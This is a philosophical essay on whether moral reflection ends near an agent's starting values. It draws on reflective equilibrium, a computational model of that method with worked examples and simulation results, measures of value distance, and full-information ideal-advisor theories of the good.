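# Does moral reflection end near the values it starts from?

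## What it means for reflection to end near where it began

In moral reflection, a person examines her own values. She asks what they imply, notices where they conflict, and sometimes gives one up. Several philosophical theories rest on this activity. *Reflective Equilibrium* (Kauppinen and Hirvelä, 2022) describes a method of ethics that starts from people's existing convictions, looks for general principles that explain them, and adjusts both to fit each other. "Ideal-advisor" theories tie what is good for a person to what a fully informed version of that person would want for her. Some AI safety researchers have proposed that powerful AI systems should serve the values people would arrive at after much more thought, rather than the ones they state today.

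All of these give weight to the values an agent would hold after reflection, so it matters how far those are from the values it starts with. One hypothesis is that an agent would end close to the commitments that matter most to it now if it reasoned about its values for as long and as well as it wished, without outside steering. The hypothesis has no single author. Writers mostly assume or deny it while arguing about other things.

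An agent's *reflective endpoint* is the set of values it would hold once a given process of reflection gave it no further reason to change them. A year of solitary reading could well lead to a different endpoint than a year of argument with opponents. The agent's *current priorities* are the commitments it ranks as most important and writes down before it starts reflecting.

Moral reflection may have no endpoint. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* contains an argument that if values are an adaptation to the environment, including the surrounding culture, they will keep changing as long as the environment does, and that no society has yet reached a final set. The argument concerns societies whose members come and go, so it doesn't show that one person reflecting under steady conditions would never settle. But if even some individuals would never settle, the hypothesis that reflection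 ends near its starting values needs to be restated in terms of how far an agent has moved after a stated amount of reflection, which is also the only version anyone could test.

Reflective stability is a related idea that is easy to mistake for ending near where one began. Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if its current way of thinking leads it to find thinking differently in that respect unacceptable. A machine that values only paperclips is stable in this sense, because it would only ever build other paperclip maximisers. Stability concerns what an agent would accept given its current views, so a stable agent can still end up far from where it began. A devout woman may find the loss of her faith unacceptable today and still lose it over ten years, through a series of small changes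 that she accepts as they come.

### Closeness and two kinds of agreement

People who ask whether reflection "converges" often confuse three claims. *Closeness*, which is what the hypothesis claims, means that a reflective endpoint lies near the agent's current priorities. *Agreement across runs* means that one agent, reflecting along different routes, would reach similar endpoints. If it fails, reflection is path-dependent, meaning that the endpoint varies with the order or framing of the considerations. *Agreement between people* means that agents who start with different values would reach similar endpoints.

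Any of these can hold without the others. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about how much of their spare income they owe to strangers. Ana starts at 20 per cent and Ben at 80. Both read the same two books, in either order, and think until they find nothing more to change in their views. Two positions count as similar if they are within 10 points of each other.

| Ana's endpoints (order 1, order 2) | Ben's endpoints (order 1, order 2) | What holds |
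| --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 28 | 72, 88 | Closeness only |
| 60, 60 | 20, 20 | Agreement across runs only |
| 42, 58 | 42, 58 | Agreement between people only |

In the top row nobody moves more than 8 points, but the order of the books makes a difference of 16 and the two readers stay 60 apart. In the middle row the order is irrelevant, and Ana and Ben have walked past each other. In the bottom row the order of the books decides everything and the starting values nothing. (This row compares Ana and Ben on the same route. If every endpoint of Ana's had to match every endpoint of Ben's, agreement between people would bring agreement across runs along with it.)

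The claims do constrain each other, though. If both of Ana's endpoints lie within 10 points of her start, they can't be more than 20 points apart. Two people can both stay close to where they began and still come to agree only if they start within 30 points of each other, because each can move up to 10 points and agreement allows a remaining gap of 10. Ana and Ben start 60 points apart, so they cannot both stay near their priorities and come to agree. Anyone who hopes for both closeness and agreement has to think that people's deepest commitments are already nearer to each other than they look.

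Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on the long-run future, accepts that some disagreements are like this but is still pessimistic about agreement between people, partly because so few have reflected much. People's values may be close now only because they haven't reflected far, and small differences could grow as they continue, just as two walkers who leave the same spot on slightly different headings are close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

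Forethought uses the walkers to argue about agreement between people, but they also illustrate how far reflection might take someone from their starting values. A walker who takes *n* equal steps in random directions typically ends about √*n* steps from the start, so roughly 10 steps away after 100 and 100 away after 10,000. Reflection can therefore end far from where it began even if nothing outside steers it. To stay close, it would need an *anchor*, which is anything in the process that makes it harder to move away from the starting values. If every step also takes the walker a fixed fraction of the way back to the start, the typical distance stops growing. Real reflection might resemble the free walk, the anchored walk, or a descent into a valley where many walkers meet, and the analogy doesn't show which.

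Forethought requires very close agreement before it counts two people as having converged. Even if both became classical utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, Forethought would not consider that enough, because they could still differ about which experiences are best. It expects that even small differences of this kind could leave each person seeing the other's ideal future as missing most of the value it might have contained. On a 10-point tolerance like Ana and Ben's, the two utilitarians would probably count as having converged.

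### Writing the priorities down first

Suppose a man ranks loyalty to his country first, honesty second and kindness to animals third. After ten years of reflection, he has dropped the loyalty. He can describe this as a large change, or he can say that loyalty was never what really mattered to him and that reflection helped him see it. If "most important commitments" means whatever survives reflection, he can always give the second description, and the hypothesis is true by definition wherever his reflection ends.

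There is a philosophical argument for the second description, so it isn't just an evasion. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, sets out a paradox adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Either a person's new values are continuous with her old ones, in which case she is only working out what she already was, or they are discontinuous, in which case the change is not her own doing. Callard thinks the paradox can be solved if values can depend on an end the person is still reaching for, and not only on the values she already has. But someone who accepts the paradox as it stands will conclude, without examining any cases, that all good reflection ends where it began.

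*Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) argues that human values are malleable, against the view that a child already holds its adult values in latent form and merely unfolds them. Ammann gives the example of a child who finds all violence atrocious. That child could grow into a pacifist, or into an adult who thinks the state must keep a monopoly on force because this keeps overall violence low. Both are reasonable developments of the same early feeling. Saying that one of them was latent all along adds an unobservable entity and predicts nothing.

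So Ammann proposes that a change of values is genuine only if it could, in the relevant sense, have gone another way. This test suits her purpose, but it doesn't work for judging closeness. In the middle row of the table, Ana goes from 20 to 60 whichever book she reads first. If nothing else could have led her elsewhere, Ammann's test would class the move as the unfolding of a fixed value, and so as no change. Yet Ana now gives strangers three times as much as she thought right when she began. To judge closeness, we have to compare the endpoint with what the agent wrote down, not with a latent value that the endpoint reveals.

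Ammann's examples of value change help show what the record should contain. One woman comes to see animals as having moral standing and gives up meat, replacing an old value with a new one. A man who prizes courage comes to prize compassion as well. Another woman, who took honesty to mean not saying false things, widens it to rule out deceiving people by other means. A bare list of words ("courage", "honesty") would show no change in the last two cases. A ranked list would show the man's change if compassion had overtaken courage. For honesty, the record would need a few test cases, such as whether a misleading silence counts as a lie. Ammann also points out that people meet situations on which they have no view yet. The record is blank on those situations, so whatever the agent comes to think about them is neither near its priorities nor far from them.

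A record of someone's starting priorities can also be too general to be useful. One of Ammann's characters learns to love poetry, and an objector says that he only ever valued pleasure and has found a new source of it. If he had written down "pleasure" as his one priority, almost any later life would fit. The extreme case is a person whose first priority is to do whatever is best. Forethought distinguishes someone who wants to help the poor, and happens to think this is best, from someone who would stop helping the poor if she learned that something else was better. Saying that the second person ended near where she began means almost nothing, because any endpoint she sincerely believed in would fit her priority. The hypothesis therefore has content only for commitments specific enough that reflection could lead someone to abandon them.

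Reflection can also end near where it began because of the procedure chosen. Forethought notes that somebody has to choose how far reflection may take a person from her starting preferences. If the procedure forbids large changes, she will end near those preferences because of that rule, whatever her values are.

### Measuring the distance

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that a process for extrapolating human values could drift without limit if its only test was whether it had come to a stop. Kaj Sotala replied that values could end up far from where they started without ending up somewhere bad. He pictured a person's values as a position in a space of a hundred dimensions, with the important values on the first ten. The position could move any distance along the other ninety without changing what the person really cared about. Sotala himself, for example, valued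 nature, literature, democracy and the human species, among other things, but wouldn't mind if his descendants had none of them, so long as they were happy and suffered little.

Armstrong asked in what sense Sotala held those values at all. Sotala answered that some were means to other things, and that he valued others for his own life without needing anyone else to share them. This seems a fair answer, and it is why the hypothesis refers to the commitments that matter most rather than to values in general. Two problems remain. First, Sotala conceded that values are not really independent of each other, so a shift on dimension 40 may also cause a shift on dimension 3. Second, "unimportant" has to mean having almost no importance, because ninety small losses can add up to a large one.

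The two also disagreed about what "far" should mean. Sotala mentioned the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all the items in two sets that appear in only one of them. Two people with the same five values are at distance 0. If one of them gains fifteen more values, the distance becomes 15/20, or 0.75, even though they still share the original five. Sotala argued that a measure like this can make any two people look as far apart as one likes.

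Armstrong proposed to measure the stakes instead. Assume (he called the assumption false) that each agent has a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes that the agent tries to make as high as possible. Write E_V(U) for the expected score by U's standard when an agent that maximises V does the choosing. The distance is then

d(U,V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U),

which is the loss to U when a V-maximiser acts in place of a U-maximiser. A value that carries little weight in U adds little to the loss, so Sotala's distinction is already built in.

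Here is an example with three options.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score by U | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Score by V | 0 | 5 | 6 |

An agent with values U picks A, and an agent with values V picks C. By U's standard, getting C instead of A is a drop from 10 to 0, so d(U,V) = 10. By V's standard, getting A instead of C is a drop from 6 to 0, so d(V,U) = 6. The distance depends on whose values are used to measure the loss. Whether reflection ends near where it began should be measured by d(U,V), where U is the agent's current priorities and V is the endpoint. A person looking back from the endpoint would compute d(V,U) instead.

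If option C is removed, the V-maximiser has to choose B, which U scores at 9, and d(U,V) falls from 10 to 1. The two agents now appear to have similar values, although neither's values have changed, because the one option that badly divided them is no longer available.

The process also works in reverse, which is more worrying. Forethought observes that people who think wellbeing is pleasure and people who think it is the satisfaction of preferences agree on a lot today, such as the value of good health. With better technology, each group could pursue its own idea of a good life more exactly, and the lives they aimed at would start to look very different. New technology plays the role of option C here. Until it widens the options, someone who has moved from one theory to the other might seem to have hardly changed their values.

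Even the fall from 10 to 1 depends on a choice of scale. Utility scores have no natural unit, so one might divide U's loss by the gap between the best and worst available options, measured by U's standard. That gives 10/10 with all three options and 1/1 without C. The distance stays at its maximum because in both cases the V-maximiser picks the worst available option by U's standard. A distance of zero means only that the other agent's choice involves no loss by U's standard. The two agents may still have different values, as when one person gives up meat for the animals' sake and another to protect her heart.

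Armstrong also noted that the measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. For example, if intermediate values M score A, B and C at 0, 6 and 5, an M-maximiser picks B. Then d(U,M) = 10 − 9 = 1 and d(M,V) = 6 − 5 = 1, but d(U,V) is still 10. An agent that moved from U to M and then to V would lose one point at each step by the values it held at the time, but ten by the values it started with. The limits worked out for Ana and Ben assumed an ordinary distance, so they don't hold for this measure. Calling someone's reflective endpoint "close" is therefore not very informative without a measure and a list of options.

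### What counts as outside steering

The hypothesis applies only where nothing outside steers the reasoning. This condition should exclude *outside optimisation pressure*, which occurs when a process selects what a reasoner encounters in order to produce some result other than the reasoner's own good reasoning. It cannot exclude all outside influence, because everyone reasons with borrowed ideas.

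Suppose Ruth is wondering whether to keep eating fish. She reads a broad review of research on whether fish feel pain, and she stops eating it. Changing in response to new information like this is part of what reflection is for. Suppose instead that an advertising agency picks out the findings in the same review that suit its client, and tests which order of them works best on readers like her. Every sentence she sees may be true, but the agency is putting pressure on her by selecting them. This kind of pressure can also come from a company that doesn't care what she eats. A video service that chooses clips to keep her watching is also aiming at something other than her reasoning well, and if the clips that hold her attention happen to be about fishing, her values may change as a side effect.

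Ordinary influence differs from the agency's mostly in degree. A friend who cooks Ruth a good lentil stew and explains why he gave up fish would like to persuade her. But he hasn't searched through thousands of things he might say to find the one that works on her, and she can answer back. If he had planned the dinner for months and adjusted his case to her every reaction, he would be getting close to what the agency does. A good teacher also selects heavily, but does so to help the student reason better, which is why the definition mentions the aim as well as the selection.

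Other pressures come from inside the agent. Ruth likes fish, is tired of the question, and wants her opinions to be consistent. Any of these might move her views a long way. If self-interest or a taste for tidy principles moves people far from their current priorities, that counts as evidence against closeness.

Pressures inside a society are harder to classify. Forethought describes how the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US federal government and a revelation to the Church's president. The federal campaign wasn't meant to improve Mormons' reasoning, so the reversal looks like a product of outside pressure. (Ammann wouldn't count compliance under threat as a change of values at all.) Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and that is a harder case. The disapproval presumably spread through families and congregations, which is ordinary influence,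 but the process that led to it began with a threat.

Forethought also raises the possibility of ideas so contagious that considering them makes a person likely to adopt them, and that then discourage any further change. Such an idea has been selected in a sense, because it spreads better than its rivals, but no process chose it for Ruth and checked whether it worked on her. It therefore falls outside the definition, and if ideas like this move people far from their priorities, closeness is false for those people.

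Much as with the priorities, whoever studies a case has to establish who or what chose the material, and for what purpose, before looking at where the reasoner ended up. Otherwise, they will be tempted to conclude that something must have steered anyone who ended up far from where she began. That would again make the hypothesis true by definition, this time through its proviso.

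## A computer model of reflective equilibrium

Three philosophers in Bern and Karlsruhe have built a computer simulation of the method of reflective equilibrium. It is a convenient first case because the reasoner's starting commitments are recorded and nobody picks the arguments the reasoner meets.

Nelson Goodman described the method of reflective equilibrium in the 1950s, for logic rather than ethics. He argued that to be justified, a rule of deduction has to agree with the particular inferences people accept, and those inferences have to agree with the rules. *Virtuously Circular*, Freivogel's (2023) doctoral thesis on the method, begins with the passage in which Goodman admits that this looks circular. Goodman thought the circle was virtuous. People drop a rule when it yields an inference they refuse to accept, and they drop an inference when it breaks a rule they refuse to change. Once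 rules and inferences agree, neither needs further justification.

John Rawls named the method and made it famous in moral philosophy with *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His reasoner starts from "considered judgements", the ones she makes when she is calm, informed and trying to get the answer right. These can be about single cases or broad standards. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the method distinguishes them from principles by their role. The judgements are the views she holds, and the principles are a proposed description of those views. When the two conflict, she can revise either. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) gives an example from Rawls. The principle that whatever the majority wants is just may seem plausible, but it conflicts with the judgement that everyone has an inviolable right to freedom of conscience, and in this case she must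 reject the principle.

Goodman and Rawls don't say in general whether a person should revise her judgments or her principles when they conflict, or how much fit between them she should give up for simpler principles. Without rules for this, nobody can work out how far the method would move her from the views she started with.

### How the model works

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) gives rules that a computer can follow. The topic is a fixed set of sentences, each paired with its negation, and a fixed list of which sentences imply which. The agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She may have no view on some sentences, and her commitments may conflict in ways she hasn't noticed, but she can't accept both a sentence and its negation. A theory is a consistent set of sentences, called principles, and its content is everything that follows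 from them.

The agent starts with some initial commitments and then alternates between two steps:

1. She holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest score.
2. She holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest score.

She stops when neither step changes anything. When several options tie for the best score, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random.

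The score, which the three philosophers call the achievement function, is a weighted sum:

Z = α_A · account + α_S · systematicity + α_F · faithfulness

The weights add up to 1. In the original examples they are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

*Account* measures how well the theory matches the current commitments. The agent gets one penalty point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 points for each sentence in the theory's content on which she has no view. If N is the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation as one, then

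account = 1 − (penalty points / N)².

*Systematicity* rewards a theory that gets a lot of content out of few principles:

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / (number of sentences in the content))².

A theory with a single principle therefore scores the full 1, even if it implies nothing but itself. (A theory with no principles scores 0.)

*Faithfulness* compares the current commitments with the initial ones. The agent gets one point for each initial commitment that she now denies or has dropped, and none for anything she has added:

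faithfulness = 1 − (penalty points / N)².

Faithfulness penalizes the agent for moving away from its initial commitments. Because the formula squares the penalty, each further departure lowers faithfulness by more. With seven sentences, giving up one initial commitment lowers faithfulness by 1/49, and giving up another lowers it by a further 3/49. Beisbart and his co-authors offer two reasons for including faithfulness. The initial commitments may have some credibility of their own, and someone who moves far enough from them may have changed the subject. Both reasons are reasonable, but how close the agent ends to its starting point then depends partly on the weight someone chose to give faithfulness. Beisbart and his co-authors make the same point about conservatism, which they expect to increase with that weight.

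The simulated agent always reaches an endpoint. Any change made by either step raises the score, so she can never return to a state she has left, and since the number of states is finite, she must eventually stop. There is no such guarantee for real people. A commenter in the forum thread *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* suggests that someone who keeps going back over old arguments might move between several sets of conclusions forever.

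### A small example worked by hand

Ruth, who was wondering about fish, can serve as the agent. Her topic has four sentences:

- Animals: it is wrong to eat any animal.
- Pigs: it is wrong to eat pigs.
- Hens: it is wrong to eat hens.
- Fish: it is wrong to eat fish.

Animals implies Pigs, Hens and Fish. Ruth starts out committed to Pigs, Hens and not-Fish, and has no view on Animals. With the original weights, three of the theories she could adopt score as follows.

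| Theory | Penalty points | Account | Systematicity | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | 1.3 | 0.894 | 1 | 0.963 |
| Pigs | 2 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.913 |
| Pigs, Hens, not-Fish | 0.3 | 0.994 | 0.750 | 0.861 |

Animals gets one penalty point for contradicting Ruth's view on fish and 0.3 for going beyond her commitments, so its account is 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.894. The last theory lists what she already thinks, so it fits almost perfectly. It gets only 0.3 penalty points, for also implying not-Animals, but loses because it needs three principles. No other theory beats Animals, so Ruth adopts it.

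Next she adjusts her commitments. Accepting Animals itself doesn't lower faithfulness, which doesn't penalise additions. If she reverses her view on fish, account rises to 1 and faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375. If she keeps it, account is 0.9375 and faithfulness is 1. She therefore reverses it whenever account has more weight than faithfulness, as it does here (0.35 against 0.10). She ends up thinking it wrong to eat pigs, hens and fish, with a score of 0.994, and makes no further changes.

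If the faithfulness weight rises to 0.46 and the other two shrink in proportion, to 0.21 and 0.33, Ruth still picks the same theory, because her commitments don't change during that step and faithfulness makes no difference. But this time she keeps not-Fish. (The switch comes at a faithfulness weight of 0.28, where she would decide at random.) She stops there, committed both to the claim that eating any animal is wrong and to the claim that eating fish is not. This is an endpoint because she has no further reason to change, but Beisbart and his co-authors wouldn't call it a reflective equilibrium, because they require the theory and the commitments to be consistent with each other.

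Ruth contradicts herself partly because she has so few sentences to choose from. If we add a fifth, that it is wrong to eat warm-blooded animals, which implies Pigs and Hens but not Fish, she adopts it as her principle. She still thinks fish are fine to eat if the anchor is strong, but she no longer contradicts herself. With the original weights, she stops having a view about fish. So the endpoint also depends on which ideas are available to her, and she never encounters a new one in this model.

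In the four-sentence case, Ruth hardly moves when the weights are 0.80 for account, 0.10 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, even though faithfulness has the same low weight as it did originally. Systematicity now counts for so little that the list of her existing judgements scores highest at the first step. She then adds not-Animals to her commitments and stops, with a score of 0.975.

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Ruth's final theory | Her final view on fish |
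| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Animals | Wrong to eat |
| 0.21, 0.33, 0.46 | Animals | Fine to eat, which contradicts her theory |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | Pigs, Hens, not-Fish | Fine to eat |

Under those last weights, her score would rise from 0.975 to 0.994 if she accepted Animals and reversed her view on fish. But the rules don't let her change her theory and her commitments at the same time, and changing the theory alone would lower her score to 0.80. She ends near where she began because she is stuck, and a person who revises her views piece by piece could presumably get stuck in the same way.

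### What the simulations found

In one of the original examples, which uses seven sentences, the same agent can reach two very different endpoints. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and not-6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and not-4. The agent starts out accepting sentences 3 to 7. Sentences 1 and 2 each explain some of these, but they can't both be true, and because the set-up is symmetrical, a random choice decides between them. If she ends with sentence 1, she keeps 3, 4 and 5, switches from 6 to not-6, and drops 7. If she ends with sentence 2, she keeps 5, 6 and 7, switches from 4 to not-4, and drops 3.

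At either endpoint, she keeps three of her five starting commitments, so she stays fairly close to where she began. But the two endpoints contradict each other on four of the seven sentences and share only sentence 5, so different runs can end in strong disagreement. If she starts with not-6 in place of 6, the tie disappears and she always ends with sentence 1.

Beisbart and his co-authors then ran 500 random sets of starting commitments through the same seven-sentence structure. In 95 per cent of cases the endpoint had the highest score of any possible state, so it is uncommon there to get stuck at a lower-scoring state, as Ruth did. Of these best-scoring endpoints, 75 per cent were also *full* equilibria, in which the commitments exactly match the theory's content. When they kept the four original examples and varied the weights at random, the figures fell to 88 and 65 per cent.

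Freivogel used the model to study convergence on a much larger scale. The simulations covered 13,000 randomly generated structures of seven sentences each, with two random starting points per structure, which makes 26,000 starting points in all. The weights were 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. (Ruth would end up opposed to eating fish under these weights too.)

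Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those, or 77 per cent, led to only one. That is fairly good agreement across runs, but the test was easy because only random tie-breaking can send the simulated agent down different paths. The agent sees every sentence at once, so the model can't show whether meeting the arguments in another order would have led the agent to a different end point.

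The figures also leave out the 12,379 starting points that never led to a full equilibrium. Freivogel excluded them because an agent who could still do better isn't fully justified, which makes sense if the question is whether the method justifies beliefs. But they should count if the question is where reflection ends, since those agents had stopped changing too. Ruth's second and third endpoints, the two in which she kept her view on fish, would both have been excluded.

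Agreement between agents was weaker. In 2,444 pairs, both agents had exactly one full equilibrium, and only 648 of these pairs, about 27 per cent, ended at the same one. Freivogel also used a looser test, which two agents pass if they could pool their commitments without contradiction. About 7 per cent of pairs passed at the start and 31 per cent at the end. Some of this increase probably came from agents removing their own contradictions rather than moving closer to each other. An agent with inconsistent commitments fails the test with everyone, and many of the random starting sets were inconsistent. On a direct measure of similarity, pairs typically ended only slightly more alike than they began, and those that started out similar tended to stay similar.

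Results from a different model are even less encouraging about agreement between people. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) guaranteed that every agent would reach an equilibrium and constrained the agents' deliberation in many ways, but still found it surprisingly hard for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

Freivogel's model greatly reduces the variety of views. For 30 of the structures, the simulations tried every possible starting point, 2,186 for each. In a typical structure, 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, and they reached only about 22 different equilibria. An equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which the process ends there. In one structure, 1,143 starting points led to 22 equilibria, and the median basin contained 23 starting points. The equilibria were still very diverse.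 In all 30 structures, every sentence appeared in some equilibrium and its negation appeared in another.

Agents can reach a shared endpoint just by adding commitments, so the fact that hundreds of starting points led to so few endpoints doesn't show how far most agents moved. Under the original weights, for example, someone who starts with Pigs and Hens and someone who starts with Hens and Fish both end up with Animals and everything it implies, and neither gives anything up.

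In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model and three variants of it, each on the same 144,000 combinations of structure, starting commitments and weights, for a total of 576,000 set-ups. One change was to replace the squared penalties with unsquared ones, because they saw no motivation for squaring in the original. Another was to let the agent consider only small revisions, because no real person compares every possible theory before choosing one. They never set the faithfulness weight to zero, because the model then breaks down. Every theory with a single principle gets a perfect score, provided the agent accepts exactly what it implies. In Ruth's case there would be eight such states, and in one of them her only principle is that eating pigs is fine. Her starting commitments would still influence which state she reached, because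 she picks her first theory to fit them, but they would no longer count in judging whether one endpoint was better than another.

A more basic limitation of all these results is that the hypothesis concerns the commitments that matter most to an agent, and the simulated agent has no priorities. The model penalizes giving up a deep conviction exactly as much as giving up a passing opinion. Beisbart and his co-authors say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add, and that they left them out to keep the number of adjustable settings low. Without weights, the simulations can show how many commitments survive reflection, but not whether the important ones do.

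### The charge that the method only tidies up prejudice

Many critics of reflective equilibrium assume that it ends near the values it starts from, and they object to it for that reason. Peter Singer made this objection in 1974, and Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare later made versions of it. As Brophy summarises Hare and Brandt, the method gives people's initial judgements unjustified weight, so it may only organise their existing biases. A person who starts with prejudices can make her views consistent with very few changes, and she will still be prejudiced at the end.

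Rawls's restriction to considered judgements is a partial answer, since it excludes what people think when they are hurried, frightened or looking after their own interests, but not prejudices they hold calmly and sincerely. Some defenders of the method would drop the restriction. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method can reach reasonable commitments even from unfiltered judgements.

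Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, tested the charge by comparing the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One, streamlining, looks for the smallest set of principles that captures the agent's initial commitments and then has her accept exactly what follows from it, as Ruth did under the third set of weights. The other keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and drops one at random if they aren't. Freivogel ran 11,250 simulations using two sets of weights. With the set that put most of the emphasis on account and systematicity, the model did better than streamlining on distance from the starting point and better than the random procedure on removing inconsistencies. With the other set, it did worse on both.

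Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium isn't too conservative if one chooses suitable weights. In this comparison, moving further from the initial commitments counts as doing better. Freivogel is therefore defending the method by arguing that a good process of reflection will not stay especially close to those commitments, while critics expect it to stay close. The result depends on the weights, and nobody has shown which weights describe real people, so I don't think it settles how far a real person would move.

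Moving further isn't necessarily an improvement, either. The arithmetic of Ruth's example doesn't depend on what the sentences mean. Suppose a slave-owner thinks that slaves may be sold and beaten, but that it is wrong to take their children. The principle that an owner may treat slaves however he likes implies that all three are permissible. With the original weights, he does what Ruth did, adopting the principle and giving up his one decent judgement because it doesn't fit.

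Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone who starts with an abhorrent moral judgement, applies the method of reflective equilibrium correctly, and still holds the judgement at the end. If that is possible, reaching equilibrium can't be enough to make a belief reasonable. This person resembles the ideally coherent Caligula, an invented emperor whose cruel aims contain no inconsistency for reflection to correct. In the model, a judgement that nothing else supports would usually disappear, whether it was abhorrent or decent. Connections to other things the agent accepts protect a judgement, and prejudices often have a whole theory supporting them.

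Norman Daniels replies that the critics have attacked too narrow a version of the method. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, judgements and principles must also fit the person's background theories, including theories of what persons are like and how societies work. Brophy explains that Daniels wanted the evidence for these theories to be largely independent of the moral views they are used to test. Otherwise the prejudice could supply its own support. Research on framing effects is an example of what Daniels has in mind. If a person learns that she gives opposite answers to the same moral question depending on its wording, she has a reason to distrust her answer even if it fits all her principles.

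Beisbart and his co-authors describe their model as narrow, but background theories can be added to it as extra constraints on which sentences can be true together. Suppose the slave-owner accepts a theory of persons that rules out his principle. Under the original weights, he then keeps only one of his three starting judgements, picked at random because the model has so few sentences and gives a large bonus to simple theories. Two times out of three, he keeps the permission to sell slaves or to beat them. Losing the principle that united his views moves him a long way without reliably improving him. For a better result, the background theory would have to count directly against selling and beating people.

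Whether reflection takes a slave owner far from his starting values depends on what else he believes. If he already thinks that pain and grief matter, whoever feels them, but has never applied this to his slaves, he could end up far from where he began, because evidence that they feel pain and grief as he does conflicts with his belief that he may beat them. An owner without that conviction can accept the same evidence and keep his values unchanged.

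## What a fully informed version of a person would want

How far the slave-owner moved depended on which facts he accepted. Ideal-advisor theories consider what a person would want if she knew every relevant fact and reasoned without mistakes. On these theories, those wants determine what is good for her, or what she has reason to do.

*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) gives cases that make it attractive to appeal to what a fully informed version of a person would want. A thirsty man no longer wants a glass of water once he learns that it contains poison. Another man wants to see someone hanged, but loses the desire when he learns that the person is the defence attorney, not the accused. In both cases the later desire seems better, and the new information seems to have improved it.

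Neither man has changed his priorities, though, since one still wants a drink and the other still wants the accused hanged. If full information only corrected people's plans in this way, it would be almost trivially true that moral reflection ends near the values it starts from. The dispute is about what else full information would change.

### What Brandt, Railton and Smith idealise

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counts a desire as rational if it would survive what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, the person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible, at times when they bear on the desire. Suppose a woman has avoided dogs since one bit her at the age of three. If her aversion would fade once she had pictured often enough how rarely dogs bite, it is irrational in Brandt's sense. He idealises her information and how vividly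 she takes it in, but leaves the rest of her psychology unchanged.

Peter Railton's 1986 account treats the informed person as an adviser. It defines a person's good as what a fully and vividly informed version of that person, free of errors in reasoning, would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, so an informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

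Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994), which is about reasons for action, uses a more idealised adviser. She has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and she also deliberates correctly, which for Smith includes making her desires fit together. She may acquire a general desire because it unifies several specific ones, and lose a specific desire that doesn't fit. This is close to reflective equilibrium applied to desires, so she could lose a commitment without learning anything new about the world, much as Ruth lost her view about fish.

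The informed person may recommend values that differ from her own. Someone who has tasted every wine might find cheap wine undrinkable and still advise their former self to go on enjoying it. The reflective endpoint is the set of values the adviser holds, so her advice could stay close to a person's current priorities even if the endpoint were far from them.

### Comparing lives that one person couldn't combine

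Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices between very different lives, such as a religious or a secular life, or a life in the arts or in business. Whichever life a person chooses, she will come to value some of what it contains. So in choosing, she would be comparing what the different people she might become would love and hate.

Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, explains why choosing between lives is harder than choosing an ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change the eater's tastes, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is deciding which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Rosati thinks an adviser who fully appreciated both lives would need a personality so changeable that it would give the adviser no basis for preferring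 either.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. In one of his examples, a person can't sample all her possible first kisses because after one she has already been kissed. If she samples lives in sequence, each life changes the person who judges the next. Ten lives can be put in 3,628,800 orders, and if even a few of those orders lead to different verdicts, she won't reach the same verdict on every run.

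One could try to fix this by having the adviser forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. The order of the lives would matter less, but she would remember being both a nun and a bond trader, and her preference between those lives would depend on her personality at that moment. Giving her no particular personality might not help. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's suggestion that full information removes the very limitations that shape people's capacity to value things as they do.

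Rosati also doubts that the adviser would have any authority, and this objection bears more directly on whether reflection ends near the values it starts from. Norlin describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this hurts them, her fully informed adviser must empathise with them, but the woman herself may lack empathy. She may then care no more about her adviser's wishes than a chocolate-hater cares what an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order. If so, the adviser's values are far from hers partly because the adviser was given a new emotional capacity before considering any arguments.

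Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that the theory could require less. The adviser might know everything the person is capable of knowing. She would then be recognisable as the same person, but her values would be more likely to stay near where they started for an uninteresting reason: she can't understand the lives most likely to change her.

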